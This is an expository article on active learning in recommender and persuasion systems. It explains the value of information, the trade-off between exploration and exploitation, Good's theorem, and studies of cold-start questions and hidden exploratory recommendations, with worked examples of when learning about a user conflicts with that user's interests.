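# Active learning in recommender and persuasion systems: when learning about the user conflicts with the user's goals

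## How a system puts a value on learning about a user

In active learning, a system chooses which data to collect. Recommender systems pick films, videos, products or news for people, and persuasion systems send messages meant to change what people do. In both, the data are users' responses, and the system collects them by choosing what to ask or show. A recommendation therefore serves the user, well or badly, and also gives the system a record of the user's reaction, which it can use later.

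Purchases play the same double role in markets for new goods, where buyers learn what a product is worth only by using it. *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning*, a QuantEcon lecture on a 1997 model by Bergemann and Välimäki, treats every purchase as both consumption and an experiment. In a recommender system, the seller usually chooses which experiment to run.

Exploration means acting to learn more, and exploitation means acting on the current best estimate. Much of the time, the same action serves both. But when the system would learn nothing useful from the user's response to the best item for now, it has a reason to show something else. An exploratory message is a message or recommendation that the system chooses at least partly to learn from the response.

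The standard mathematical model of this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In it, a system repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. The horizon is the number of later interactions in which the system can use what it learned. Regret is the payoff it lost by not choosing the best option from the start. Many methods aim to keep regret low. Thompson sampling, for example, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. A more basic problem is how to estimate the value of a user's response before receiving it.

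### Information gain and the value of information

A system that reasons in the Bayesian way holds probabilities about the user and revises them by Bayes' rule. Its prior $P(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to each type of user $\theta$ before a response. Its posterior is the probability after it. If message $m$ draws response $y$ (silence counts as a response too), the posterior is

$$P(\theta \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \theta, m)\,P(\theta)}{P(y \mid m)}.$$

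Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has none. The information gain of a message is the expected fall in entropy from seeing the response:

$$IG(m) = H(P) - \sum_y P(y \mid m)\,H\big(P(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

The expected value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions. Write $u(a,\theta)$ for the payoff of taking action $a$ with a user of type $\theta$. For one later decision,

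$$EVI(m) = \sum_y P(y \mid m)\,\max_a E[u(a,\theta) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a E[u(a,\theta)].$$

The first term is the payoff the system can expect if it waits for the response and then picks the best action. The second is the payoff it can expect if it picks now. The difference is in the units of the payoff (clicks, sales, patients cured), so, unlike a measure in bits, one can compare it directly with whatever the system gives up to get the response.

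Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took the first measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to experiments meant to add to knowledge about the world rather than to settle a decision. Decision theorists developed the second measure at about the same time. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, treated the utility of an experiment as the sum of two parts, one for what the sampling itself costs or yields and one for the decision that follows.

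Howard (1966) thought that Shannon's measure of information should not be used in decisions at all. Under that measure, news of losing everything on the stock market carries as much information as news of having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract and wins it if it bids below its rivals. Its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the company's best bid is 5/4 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96.

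The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide, which in Shannon's terms makes one bit of difference, and yet the knowledge is worth 27 times as much. The reason lies in what the company can do with it. Knowing the rival bid, it can decide whether to win. Knowing its own cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money. (Both facts together are worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two.)

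### Two messages and an uncertain user

Suppose a system can send either of two messages to a user it knows little about. All users respond to message A 50% of the time. "Keen" users respond to message B 75% of the time, and "cool" users 25%. The system estimates a 40% chance that this user is keen. Only responses count as value, so value can be measured in percentage points of response rate.

B's expected rate is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 25 = 45%. A is better today, by 5 points.

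Suppose the system sends B once anyway, when the odds that the user is keen are 2 to 3. A response is three times as likely from a keen user as from a cool one, so it triples those odds. Silence is three times as likely from a cool user, so it cuts the odds to a third of their starting value.

- With probability 45% the user responds. The odds go to 2 to 1, the posterior is 66.7%, and B's expected rate on the next message is 58.3%. B is now the better message.
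- With probability 55% the user stays silent. The odds go to 2 to 9, the posterior is 18.2%, and B's expected rate drops to 34.1%. The system goes back to A and its 50%.

The average over the two outcomes is 0.45 × 58.33 + 0.55 × 50 = 53.75%. Without the trial, every later message would have been A, at 50%. So the trial loses 5 points once and gains 3.75 points on each later message. The net result is a loss of 1.25 points with one later message, a gain of 2.5 with two, and a gain of 32.5 with ten.

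The 3.75 is a slight underestimate because it assumes that the system stops learning after the trial. Over three messages, always sending A earns an expected 150 points, while trying B once and then sticking with either A or B earns 152.5. If the system also switches back to A when a second B gets no response, it earns about 153.4.

If the system knew the user's type, it would send B to keen users and A to cool ones, for an average of 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 50 = 60%. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 points per later message, the most that learning the type could add, and one trial of B captures a little over a third of that. A system that always sends A has an expected regret of the same 10 points per message.

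The trial of B yields 0.18 bits of information. A message that got the user to disclose whether their birthday falls in the first or second half of the year would yield a full bit if the two were equally likely, more than five times as much. But that information has no value here, because knowing the user's birthday doesn't help the system choose between A and B. The birthday message therefore ranks first by information gain but last by value of information.

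Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, partly fix the measure by counting only the reduction in uncertainty about which action is best, so the birthday would score zero. This removes what they call irrelevant information, but another gap between bits and value appears as soon as the prior changes.

### When no single response changes the choice

If the same user has a 20% chance of being keen, B's expected response rate is 35%, so trying B instead of A lowers the expected rate by 15 points. A response raises the odds that the user is keen from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of 42.9%. B's expected rate is then 46.4%, still below A's. No response lowers the odds, so the next message will be A whether or not the user responds.

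| | Prior 40% keen | Prior 20% keen |
|---|---|---|
| B's expected rate today | 45% | 35% |
| Cost of one trial of B | 5 points | 15 points |
| B's expected rate after a response | 58.3% | 46.4% |
| Information gain of one trial | 0.18 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Gain per later message from one trial | 3.75 points | 0 |
| Value of knowing the type, per later message | 10 points | 5 points |

The trial gives the system relevant information, but not enough to act on. Two responses in a row would be enough, because they raise the odds to 9 to 4 and B's expected rate to 59.6%. Two responses have a probability of 16.25%, so a pair of trials adds an average of 0.1625 × 9.6, or about 1.56 points, per later message. The sensible plan is to send B once and send it again only if the user responds. This plan has an expected loss of 16.25 points, which the later gains make up if at least eleven messages follow.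 A plan that also went back to A after later silences would make up the loss a little sooner.

A graph of the best available response rate against the probability that the user is keen shows why the value of learning can be zero. The line is flat at 50% until that probability reaches one half, because the system chooses A, and then climbs because the system chooses B. A response moves the system's belief above or below the prior, but the average of the possible posteriors equals the prior. Learning has value only if one of those posteriors is on the other side of the bend from the prior. A single response can move the belief past the bend from a prior of 40% but not from 20%, and the threshold is 25%. De Lara and Gossner (2019) use the same geometry, in which each action is optimal on its own region of beliefs, to derive a necessary and sufficient condition for information to have positive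 value.

Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the value of information need not show diminishing returns, as Whitmeyer recounts in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024). *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that the first small amount of information is almost always worth nothing, because a weak signal barely changes beliefs and so doesn't change the decision-maker's choice unless they were indifferent to begin with. How general this pattern is depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer shows that returns diminish throughout under one natural measure but almost never do under another.

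When trials are limited, it can therefore be better to concentrate them on fewer users. Given two users at 20%, one trial on each has no value, while two trials on one of them have some. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* reports the same pattern in the general problem of picking the best of several alternatives. When many of them look alike, it is often better to ignore some completely and concentrate on the rest.

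A system that looks only one step ahead would send message A to the 20% user forever, however long the horizon, and give up an expected 5 points per message. Russo and Van Roy criticize the knowledge gradient for this kind of shortsightedness. That method values each observation by its effect on the very next decision, and in some simple problems it picks an inferior action in every period. It misses what they call cumulating information, which is feedback that improves choices only when combined with later feedback.

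*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. One more observation usually does not change which option looks best, so a greedy agent stops observing too early. The paper's rule estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to look as good as the best, then compares the total penalty for those observations with the regret of committing now. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but its performance suffered less when the penalty per observation changed.

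### When it pays to send the worse message

The example generalises easily. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is keen, $a$ the response rate of message A, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rates of message B among keen and cool users, with $b_1 > a > b_2$. If A is the better message today, a single trial of B has an immediate loss $L$ and a gain $G$ on each later message:

$$L = a - \big(p\,b_1 + (1-p)\,b_2\big),$$

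$$G = \max\big\{0,\;\; p\,b_1(b_1 - a) - (1-p)\,b_2(a - b_2)\big\}.$$

The first product in $G$ is what the system wins when a keen user responds and it switches to B. The second is what it loses when a cool user happens to respond and it switches by mistake. With $N$ later messages, and no learning after the trial, the trial pays if $NG > L$. A system that maximises its own expected payoff will therefore send the worse message on purpose only under these conditions:

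1. Later choices exist. On the last message before the user leaves for good, there is nothing to set against the loss.
2. The user is uncertain to the system. If $p$ is 0 or 1, no response can move it.
3. Types respond differently to the message. This is why A teaches nothing in the example, however often the system sends it.
4. Some response, or some run of responses, would change a later choice.
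5. The total gain over the horizon exceeds the total loss during the trials.
6. No cheaper source gives the same information.

The inequality already includes most of the conditions in the list. They are listed separately because they fail for different reasons in a working system, and because an outsider can check them one at a time to find out whether a poor recommendation was an experiment.

Information about a user is worth more when the system has more time left to use it. Krueger and colleagues note that if an agent declines an observation that carries a penalty, it has the same knowledge at the next step and less time to use it, so the value of the observation can only have fallen. Similarly, sending message A gives the system no new information, so if message B is worth trying at all, it is worth trying at the start. New users can therefore expect more than their share of exploratory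 messages. One of Krueger and colleagues' algorithms makes the number of penalized observations proportional to the value of the information and to the number of episodes remaining, and inversely proportional to the penalty.

The obvious way to learn a user's type at a smaller loss is to ask. At the 40% prior, a sign-up question that revealed the type would be worth 10 points per later message, and a trial of B would then have no value. But questions take people's time, and the system should account for that. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, gives a rule that does so for a robot that may interrupt its human operator. For each possible question, the robot computes the expected gain from the answer minus a penalty for asking, and it asks the best question only if the result is positive. In a small simulated grid world, questions chosen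 this way added an average of 0.715 to the robot's long-run reward, compared with 0.382 for random questions. The rule is optimal only if the robot gets one question and never revises its plan after the answer, so it is myopic, like the other one-step methods.

*Free Information Acquisition* shows that the promise of free information later can lead a decision-maker to acquire more now. For the 20% user, a trial today is worthless on its own, but it gains value if the user will give one free response to B tomorrow anyway, because the two results together might change the choice.

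### Good's theorem

The discussion so far concerns information that a system must give something up to get. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that an ideal Bayesian agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses, and that the agent raises its expected utility if the observation might change the choice.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let the hypotheses be $H_i$, the possible outcomes of the observation $E_k$, and the utility of act $j$ under hypothesis $i$ be $u_{ij}$. An agent who looks first can pick a separate best act for each outcome. An agent who does not look must pick one act for all of them. The claim is then that

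$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

which is true because a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, offer a comparison with taxes. A government that may choose the best tax regime for each state separately cannot do worse, on its own measure, than one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, since it can always choose the same regime everywhere.

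Bad news about a user can lower the response rate a system expects, but learning it doesn't leave the system worse off. Suppose the system thinks there is a 60% chance that the user in the example is keen. B is then the better message, with an expected rate of 55%. If the system sends B and the user doesn't respond, the probability that the user is keen falls to one third, and the best expected rate is now 50%, from A. This 5-point drop corrects an estimate that was too high for this user, given the silence. Under the new beliefs, B's expected rate is 41.7%, so switching to A adds 8.3 points. Cohn and colleagues define gain by comparing the new plan with the old one under the new beliefs, so their gain is never negative.

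The result is older than its name. Torsell traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson and to L. J. Savage's 1954 book. Frank Ramsey had proved it even earlier in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note published sixty years after his death.

The result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, adopting the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. It also assumes that making the observation uses no resources, including time, and forgoes no other opportunities. The observation must not affect anything that the success of later acts depends on. Finally, the possible outcomes must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur, and the agent must learn which one.

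Philosophers have challenged most of these assumptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Ahmed and Salow challenge the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty positions, where a glance tells you the hand's position to within one either way. If the hand points at 53, you are left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you come to favour "even", which is wrong. If it points at an even number, you wrongly come to favour "odd". Suppose you are offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is even and the other paying $1 if it is odd. If you look first, you will buy the losing bet every time, and you can work this out beforehand. The example depends on the disputed view that perception can give people evidence without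 their knowing exactly what that evidence is.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to agents who learn things without becoming certain of them. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs.

The unmarked clock is not much of a problem for a system that logs clicks, because it knows whether a click occurred. Two other assumptions are harder to meet. The theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing to observe, but sending B gives up 5 points at the 40% prior. It also assumes that observing does not change what is observed, but a message can change the person who receives it. Even if the proof were repaired, the theorem would still be about the utilities of the agent that observes and then chooses. For a recommender system, it would show that the system's expected payoff never falls,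 and the user's interests would count only as far as that payoff includes them.

### Who pays and who gains

That leaves room for four conflicts. They often occur together, but they have different causes and different remedies.

The mildest conflict is between a user's interests now and the same user's interests later. In the 40% case, the user gets a worse message today but better ones from tomorrow, and many people would accept that trade if asked. It can still go wrong, because the system has to guess how many more messages the user will see. A user with an even chance of leaving after each message will see only one more on average, and the trial is a net loss for them.

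A user's interests can also conflict with those of other users. Suppose the unknown is the message rather than the person: B has a 40% chance of working well on everybody and a 60% chance of working badly on everybody. The arithmetic stays the same, but one person's response now improves the messages that a million others receive. That person loses the 5 points and may never return to benefit. Because the system can use what it learns so many times, almost any loss to one user is worthwhile for the system. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who is deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director measures the benefit in patients cured, and measures the loss from further experiments in the same unit, by their effect on cures among the patients in the trial. The calculation is sound, even though the patients who bear the loss and the patients who benefit are different people.

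The user's interests can also conflict with those of the operator, the company or agency that runs the system. The example counted a response as a payoff, which is how an operator would count it. Suppose B is an offer of expensive credit, and keen users are those who take it and regret it. The trial of B is still worth 3.75 points per later message to the operator, because it lets the system send the offer to the people it hurts most. Better information about these users leaves them worse off. Two terms help distinguish this conflict from honest error. The apparent objective is the goal that a user or observer would attribute to the system from its stated purpose or its messages. The actual objective is the quantity that the system's choices maximise, including any value it places on learning.

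Finally, a system can pursue learning for its own sake if its designer rewards information gain directly, as a stand-in for the value of information, which is much harder to compute over a long horizon. (A designer can also make the opposite mistake and build an agent that gives no weight to learning.) Take the 20% user again, with room for only one trial. A bonus of more than about 122 points per bit is enough to make the system send B, giving up 15 points, even though it will send A afterwards whether or not the user responds. Someone who saw B go out would suppose that the system rated this user as likely to be keen, when it rated them as unlikely to be.

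## Which films to ask a new user about

A film recommender has no data on a person who has just signed up, so it usually begins by prompting them to rate films. It uses these ratings for collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of a film from the ratings of other people. If the people who agree with you about ten films also liked an eleventh, the system predicts that you will like it too.

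A question wastes a new user's time if the system can already guess the answer or the user can't give one. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of each. A food recommender learns little by asking whether you like vanilla ice cream, because most people do, and a travel recommender learns little by asking whether you liked Burkina Faso, because most people have never been there.

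### The MovieLens study

Rashid and colleagues belonged to GroupLens, the research group at the University of Minnesota behind the film site MovieLens. They compared six ways of choosing films for a newcomer to rate:

- Random: any film in the database, with equal probability.
- Classique, the site's existing method: one film per page from a hand-made list of popular films, and the rest at random.
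- Popularity: the films with the most ratings.
- Entropy: the films whose existing ratings are spread most evenly over the five possible scores.
- Popularity times entropy: the films with the highest product of the two. A variant uses the logarithm of the number of ratings.
- Item-item: once the user has rated something, films that people who rated it have also rated.

They first simulated sign-up with the records of 7,335 users who had each rated at least 200 films. For each user, the program selected between 30 and 90 films to show, looked up any ratings the user had given them, and used those to predict the user's other ratings. They measured accuracy by the average gap between predicted and actual ratings.

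Item-item found by far the most films that people could rate, and entropy found the fewest. For a given number of films shown, popularity times entropy gave the most accurate predictions, popularity came close behind, and entropy did very badly. Surprisingly, item-item's predictions from 57 ratings were about as inaccurate as the random method's from eight. Rashid and colleagues suspected that item-item kept asking about similar films. A Star Trek fan, for example, would rate one Star Trek film after another, and the later ratings would add little to the first.

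The live test covered the 351 people who joined MovieLens over ten days. The site showed them pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten.

| Method | Average pages before finishing | Gave up during sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1.9 | 10 of 91 |
| Item-item | 2.3 | 10 of 92 |
| Log popularity times entropy | 4.0 | 13 of 92 |
| Classique | 7.0 | 16 of 76 |

The page counts include only people who finished, so they understate the effort in groups where many gave up. People in the Classique group had declined to try an experimental method and may have been less patient to begin with. The live test did not measure accuracy, because newcomers had no other ratings to check predictions against.

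The live test left out pure entropy after a pilot in which two users each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate.

### Why the most informative films are often obscure

The entropy of a film's ratings describes only the people who rated it. A film with two ratings, a 1 and a 5, has an entropy of one bit, although two ratings are almost no evidence. Among films with more ratings, entropy hardly varies with popularity. The number of ratings falls roughly exponentially from the best-known films down, so most films are obscure, including most of those with the highest entropy. If the user hasn't seen any of these, the system collects no ratings.

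Multiplying by popularity corrects for this. If only one user in a hundred has seen a film whose rating would yield 2 bits, showing it yields 0.02 bits on average. If 40 in a hundred have seen a film whose rating would yield 1.5 bits, showing it yields 0.6, thirty times as much. In the MovieLens data, popularity varied so much more than entropy that the product ranked films almost exactly as popularity alone did. Rashid and colleagues therefore switched to the logarithm of popularity for the live test, which gave entropy more weight but meant newcomers had to go through about two extra pages.

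They conclude that combining the two measures improves accuracy but requires more effort. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy result comes from the plain product and the effort result from the logarithmic variant. Still, *Addressing the Cold User Problem*, which used data from the web shop of the Dutch department store de Bijenkorf, also got its best results by combining an item's popularity with the spread of opinion about it.

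Another remedy is to treat "I don't know it" as an answer. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Gharahighehi, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) builds on a decision tree that chooses the next question based on whether the person likes an item, dislikes it or doesn't know it. In tests on old music ratings, asking about genres as well as artists helped at first, but from the thirteenth question on, asking only about artists worked better.

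A new user's answers mostly benefit that user, but they also affect other users. Rashid and colleagues warn that a site which asks only about popular films may recommend only popular films, while item-item questions may split users into small groups with little in common. They suggest also asking about a few random films, which takes each new user a little more effort, partly to improve other users' recommendations.

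For years, MovieLens required new users to rate 15 films. GroupLens tested its algorithms on old data and reported the results in *recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*. The best algorithm needed only two or three ratings from a user to beat a list of the highest-rated films on most measures. Another needed at least 13 to predict ratings more accurately than the films' average ratings did.

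### What an answer is worth

The MovieLens methods all choose films without regard to how the system will use the answer. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2003) applies the expected value of information to film ratings, choosing questions by how much the answers are expected to improve the system's recommendations.

The system begins with a probability for each rating $r$ that the user might give to each unrated film $j$, based on the ratings $\mathbf{r}$ it already has. It then finds the film with the highest expected rating, which is the one it would recommend now. That expected rating is the value of its present knowledge:

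$$V(\mathbf{r}) = \max_j \sum_r r\,P(R_j = r \mid \mathbf{r}).$$

To value a question about film $q$, it finds the best recommendation after each possible rating $r_q$, averages over these answers and subtracts the value it started with:

$$EVOI(q) = \sum_{r_q} P(R_q = r_q \mid \mathbf{r})\,V(\mathbf{r}, r_q) - V(\mathbf{r}).$$

Suppose a new user has a 50% chance of being a horror fan. The system can recommend a comedy that both groups would rate 3.8 on average, or a new horror film that fans would rate 4.8 and others 2.2. The horror film's expected rating is 3.5, so the system would pick the comedy. But it could first ask about an old horror film that 80% of fans and 20% of other people like. If the user likes the old film, the expected rating of the new one rises to 4.28, and the system recommends it. If not, the system still recommends the comedy, at 3.8. The two answers are equally likely,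 so asking first raises the expected rating of the recommended film by 0.24 points, to 4.04.

If half the fans and half the others like a film, asking a new user about it doesn't help reveal which group they belong to. This is true even though the film's ratings have the highest possible entropy, or uncertainty, for a yes-or-no answer.

In *Online Queries for Collaborative Filtering*, an earlier version of the work, Boutilier and Zemel count delay, bandwidth and mental effort as drawbacks of asking. Like Cohn and colleagues with their robot, they ask the best question only if its value outweighs its drawbacks. Someone has to decide how many rating points a user's time is worth, because the formula doesn't determine this. The system also stops considering a film for recommendation once the user has rated it, so asking about the current favourite can have a negative value.

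With 1,003 films and six possible ratings, choosing one question takes about six million updates. To reduce this work, Boutilier and colleagues calculated in advance how far any answer could shift the prediction for any other film, and kept only a representative set of questions. Results with 406 candidate films were close to those with the full set, while results with 215 were worse but still much better than with random questions.

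The main experiment used EachMovie, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 6, and tested 1,000 users at a time. The system started with between one and ten of a user's ratings and could ask for one more. The researchers then measured how much closer its recommendation came to the best available film, judged by the user's real ratings. Questions chosen by expected value improved the recommendation significantly more than random ones, especially when the system had only a few ratings. The average gain was small, at most about 0.12 points per question, partly because for many users no question would have helped much. A system that stopped asking those users would have gained more per question.

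Questions chosen by entropy did no better than random ones. This failure differs from the one at MovieLens because Boutilier and colleagues could only ask about films the user had rated, so every question had an answer. The same restriction makes their own method look better than it is, since the method doesn't consider whether a user is likely to have seen the film. If only a quarter of new users had seen the old horror film, and not having seen it revealed nothing about them, the question would be worth 0.06 points instead of 0.24.

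Like other one-step methods, theirs can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering* criticizes the calculation for treating one estimated model as if it were correct. Recent work keeps the approach and looks for better starting probabilities. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns them from other people's complete profiles, and *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gets them from a language model. Predictions about new users were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate with the language model's probabilities than with an uninformed start.

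### When the recommendation is the question

After sign-up, a recommender can keep learning about the user through exploratory recommendations. The MIT Media Lab project page *Active-Learning Smart Agents* calls these "learning" recommendations, as opposed to "selling" ones, and accepts that they will be lower in quality.

A sign-up question takes about the same time whether the user loved the film or hated it. With a recommendation, the cost depends on the answer. If the user enjoys the film, the system has learned something for free, and if not, the user has wasted an evening. Passos, Van Gael and colleagues, in *A penny for your thoughts?*, build this into a rule for choosing a whole list of films $S$. Write $R(S)$ for the number of films on the list that the user likes, $l$ for a possible pattern of likes and dislikes, and $N$ for the number of lists the user will see. The system picks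 the list that maximises

$$E[R(S)] + \alpha \sum_l P(l \mid S)\,\max_{S_2,\dots,S_N} \sum_{i=2}^{N} E[R(S_i) \mid l].$$

The first term is what the user gets today. The second is what the user can expect from all later lists once the system has seen the reaction, and $\alpha$ sets how much those lists count. A film that the user will probably dislike lowers the first term, so if two films are equally informative, the system shows the one the user is more likely to enjoy.

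In a simulation with MovieLens data, this rule chose films with an average rating of 4.69 to 4.71 stars, depending on the settings. Always choosing the films with the highest predicted ratings gave 4.59, and random choice gave 3.77. There are three reasons to treat these results with caution. The "true" ratings were another model's predictions, and Passos and colleagues admit that such a simulation may favour one method without anyone noticing. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 made almost no difference, so the result gives little guidance on how heavily to weigh the future. Finally, a method that chose the highest predicted ratings nine times in ten and chose at random otherwise scored 3.78, although the weighted average of 4.59 and 3.77 should be about 4.5.

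They also surveyed 67 friends and colleagues, who each judged ten lists of five films. Of the films they had already seen, people liked 83.9% of those chosen by the new rule and 82.3% of those chosen by predicted rating alone. Of the films they hadn't seen, they wanted to see 39.2% of those chosen by the new rule and 35.4% of those chosen by predicted rating. Passos and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but the survey could collect at most 3,350 judgements, and by an ordinary calculation the 1.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The survey does suggest that exploration needn't make the recommendations worse for users, even over as few as ten lists.

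*Unifying recommendation and active learning for human-algorithm interactions* (Yang, Whritner and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler rule. The system estimates the probability $P$ that the user will like each item and shows the item whose $P$ is closest to a chosen number $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the $\alpha$ above). At $\alpha = 1$ it shows the item the user is most likely to like. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it shows the item with the most uncertain prediction, which is pure active learning. Values between 0.5 and 1 mix the two.

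Testing the rule required people whose tastes were known exactly. Online participants trained to tell apart two kinds of "antenna", drawn as circles with a line across. One kind picked up a station called Beat and the other a station called Sonic. Participants then pretended to prefer one station and marked 20 antennas, one at a time, as liked or disliked, while the algorithm learned from their answers. Thirty participants used each version of the algorithm.

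| Version | Final accuracy in predicting likes and dislikes | Examples before about 95% of those shown were liked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | never |
| Active learning (0.5) | 92% | never |
| 0.55 | 93% | 12 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 16 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 4 |
| Pure recommendation (1) | 81% | 4 |

At 0.95, participants liked what they saw as quickly as under pure recommendation, and the algorithm learned a much better model of their taste. According to Yang and colleagues, this was because it soon stopped showing disliked antennas and explored the uncertain cases among the liked ones. Pure recommendation kept to safe choices, so it never learned the boundary between antennas that participants liked and those they didn't.

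The researchers claim in their conference slides that this "overcomes the tradeoff", which is too strong. Among participants who never made a mistake, the trade-off reappeared: the closer $\alpha$ was to 1, the sooner people liked what they saw and the less the algorithm learned. For everyone else, errors obscured the pattern, because people answer least reliably about borderline cases, which are the ones active learning asks about. The researchers also excluded 24 of the 180 participants and reversed the answers of 22 who had apparently mixed up which station to prefer. Participants also lost nothing by seeing an antenna they "disliked".

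### What the user can see

Users can see what a sign-up page is for. Newcomers to MovieLens knew that the site wanted ratings to learn their taste, and they could leave if rating films was too much trouble, as 49 of the 351 did. They couldn't see why the site had picked those films, but this mattered little. By contrast, an exploratory recommendation looks like any other, so users can't tell that it is also meant to learn about them and can't refuse that use. The two experiments on combining recommendation with learning don't show how people react to a hidden purpose, since Passos and colleagues openly asked for a verdict on every film and Yang and colleagues told participants that they were teaching an algorithm.

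Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, tested hidden exploration on more than 600 people who were choosing a film to watch. A panel recommended five films at a time, and anywhere from none to all five were random. According to Microsoft's account of the study, *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With many random films, all three ratings fell, and people clicked less, which left the system with less to learn from.

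An operator could read this as permission to hide a moderate amount of exploration. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) criticises the common assumption that more exploration is fine as long as performance doesn't drop sharply, and looks for the point where exploration stops being useful to the person.

Labelling the films a system shows to learn about a user may yield more data than hiding them among the recommendations. In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Kim (2021) had 94 people choose a film with each of two designs. One mixed random films into the recommendations, where they made up 40% of each list. The other put them in a separate panel labelled "Random movies". People interacted with an average of 1.71 random films when these were labelled and 0.97 when they were hidden. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement that the system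 "can be trusted" was 3.17 with the label and 2.94 without it, and overall satisfaction was 3.30 with the label and 3.01 without it. Moving the random films to a separate panel also left a cleaner list of recommendations, so the label may not account for all of these differences.

Some participants noticed the hidden films but misunderstood their purpose. One complained that the recommended films were "very dissimilar to each other" and concluded that the algorithm was bad. The system had shown the hidden films to test how people would respond to them.

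## Showing a customer products known to be worse

An exploratory film recommendation might turn out to be the user's favourite. A shop can go further and offer a customer a product it knows isn't the best choice, because the customer's reaction will show which product is. Russo and Van Roy compare algorithms in simple models, several of which represent shops. Some of the algorithms never make such an offer, even when it would help the customer, and another keeps making it to get information that nobody needs.

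Here, an option is "not the best choice" if, for each kind of customer, some other option would pay more. It can still pay the most on average when the shop doesn't yet know what the customer is like, so offering it isn't always a sacrifice.

### Four ways to choose

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options, which could be products that a shop features. The shop has featured products 1 and 2 a thousand times each and sold them 600 and 400 times. It has featured product 3 only five times and sold it twice. A greedy system, which always picks the product with the highest estimated sales rate, will feature product 1 from now on. But after only five trials, product 3 still has an 18% chance of being the one that sells best, if all sales rates were equally likely at the start.

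An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm calculates the highest average payoff that is still plausible for each option and picks the option with the largest result. One common version adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ to an option's average so far, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of times the system has tried that option. The results are 0.72 for product 1, 0.52 for product 2 and 2.14 for product 3, so the shop features product 3. The bonus is deliberately large, so a result can exceed 1 even though a sales rate cannot. An option's bonus shrinks with each trial, so if product 3 keeps selling badly, the shop goes back to product 1.

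Thompson sampling draws one plausible sales rate for each product from the posterior and features the product with the highest draw. In the example, it features product 1 about 82% of the time, product 3 about 18% and product 2 almost never. The rule has no term for the value of learning, and according to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), existing theory doesn't make clear what the method optimises. The method dates from 1933. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a live test with millions of users.

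The knowledge gradient does have such a term. Let $\mu_a$ be the expected payoff of option $a$, $V_t$ the highest of these expected payoffs in round $t$, and $T$ the last round. The system picks the option that maximises

$$\mu_a + (T-t)\big(E[V_{t+1} \mid a] - V_t\big).$$

The bracketed term is the expected value of information for one later decision. The rule multiplies this value by the number of rounds left, as if the system would learn nothing more after this round.

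Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy propose, weighs regret against information. It chooses a probability for each option, and $\pi$ stands for the whole set of probabilities. Let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the expected regret in this round, compared with the option that is truly best for this customer. Let $g(\pi)$ be the expected information gain about which option that is. The system picks the $\pi$ that minimises the information ratio,

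$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}.$$

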